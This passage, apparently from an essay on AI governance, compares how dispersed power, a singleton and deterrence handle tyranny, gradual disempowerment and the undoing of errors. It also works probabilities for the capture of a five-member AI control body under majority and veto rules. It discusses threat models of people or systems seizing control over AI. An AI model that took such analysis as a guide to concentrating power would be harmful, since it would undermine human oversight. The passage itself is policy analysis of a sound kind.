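| Whether errors can be undone | Easily if the controller accepts correction, perhaps never if it doesn't | Often, by copying a better-run rival, but not after a catastrophic war | Easily for local mistakes, with difficulty if everyone must change at once |

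Dispersing power does the most to prevent tyranny, but it leaves in place the competition that drives gradual disempowerment. A singleton could end that competition, though it would have the least need to listen to people. Deterrence has both problems to some degree, but it requires the least change from the world as it is.

The arrangements can also be combined. A world body might control only the most dangerous AI projects and leave everything else to separate states, much like Bostrom's quiet singleton. This body would still have to be stronger than anyone it restrained, so its internal rules would matter a great deal.

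Suppose the controlling body has five members, and each independently has a 10% chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control. If any three members can act together, the chance that tyrants control the body is just under 1%, compared with 10% for a single ruler. If every member has a veto, as on the MIRI draft's Executive Council, tyrants must capture all five to take over the body. But there is a 41% chance that they capture at least one member, who could then block the body from stopping a dangerous project.
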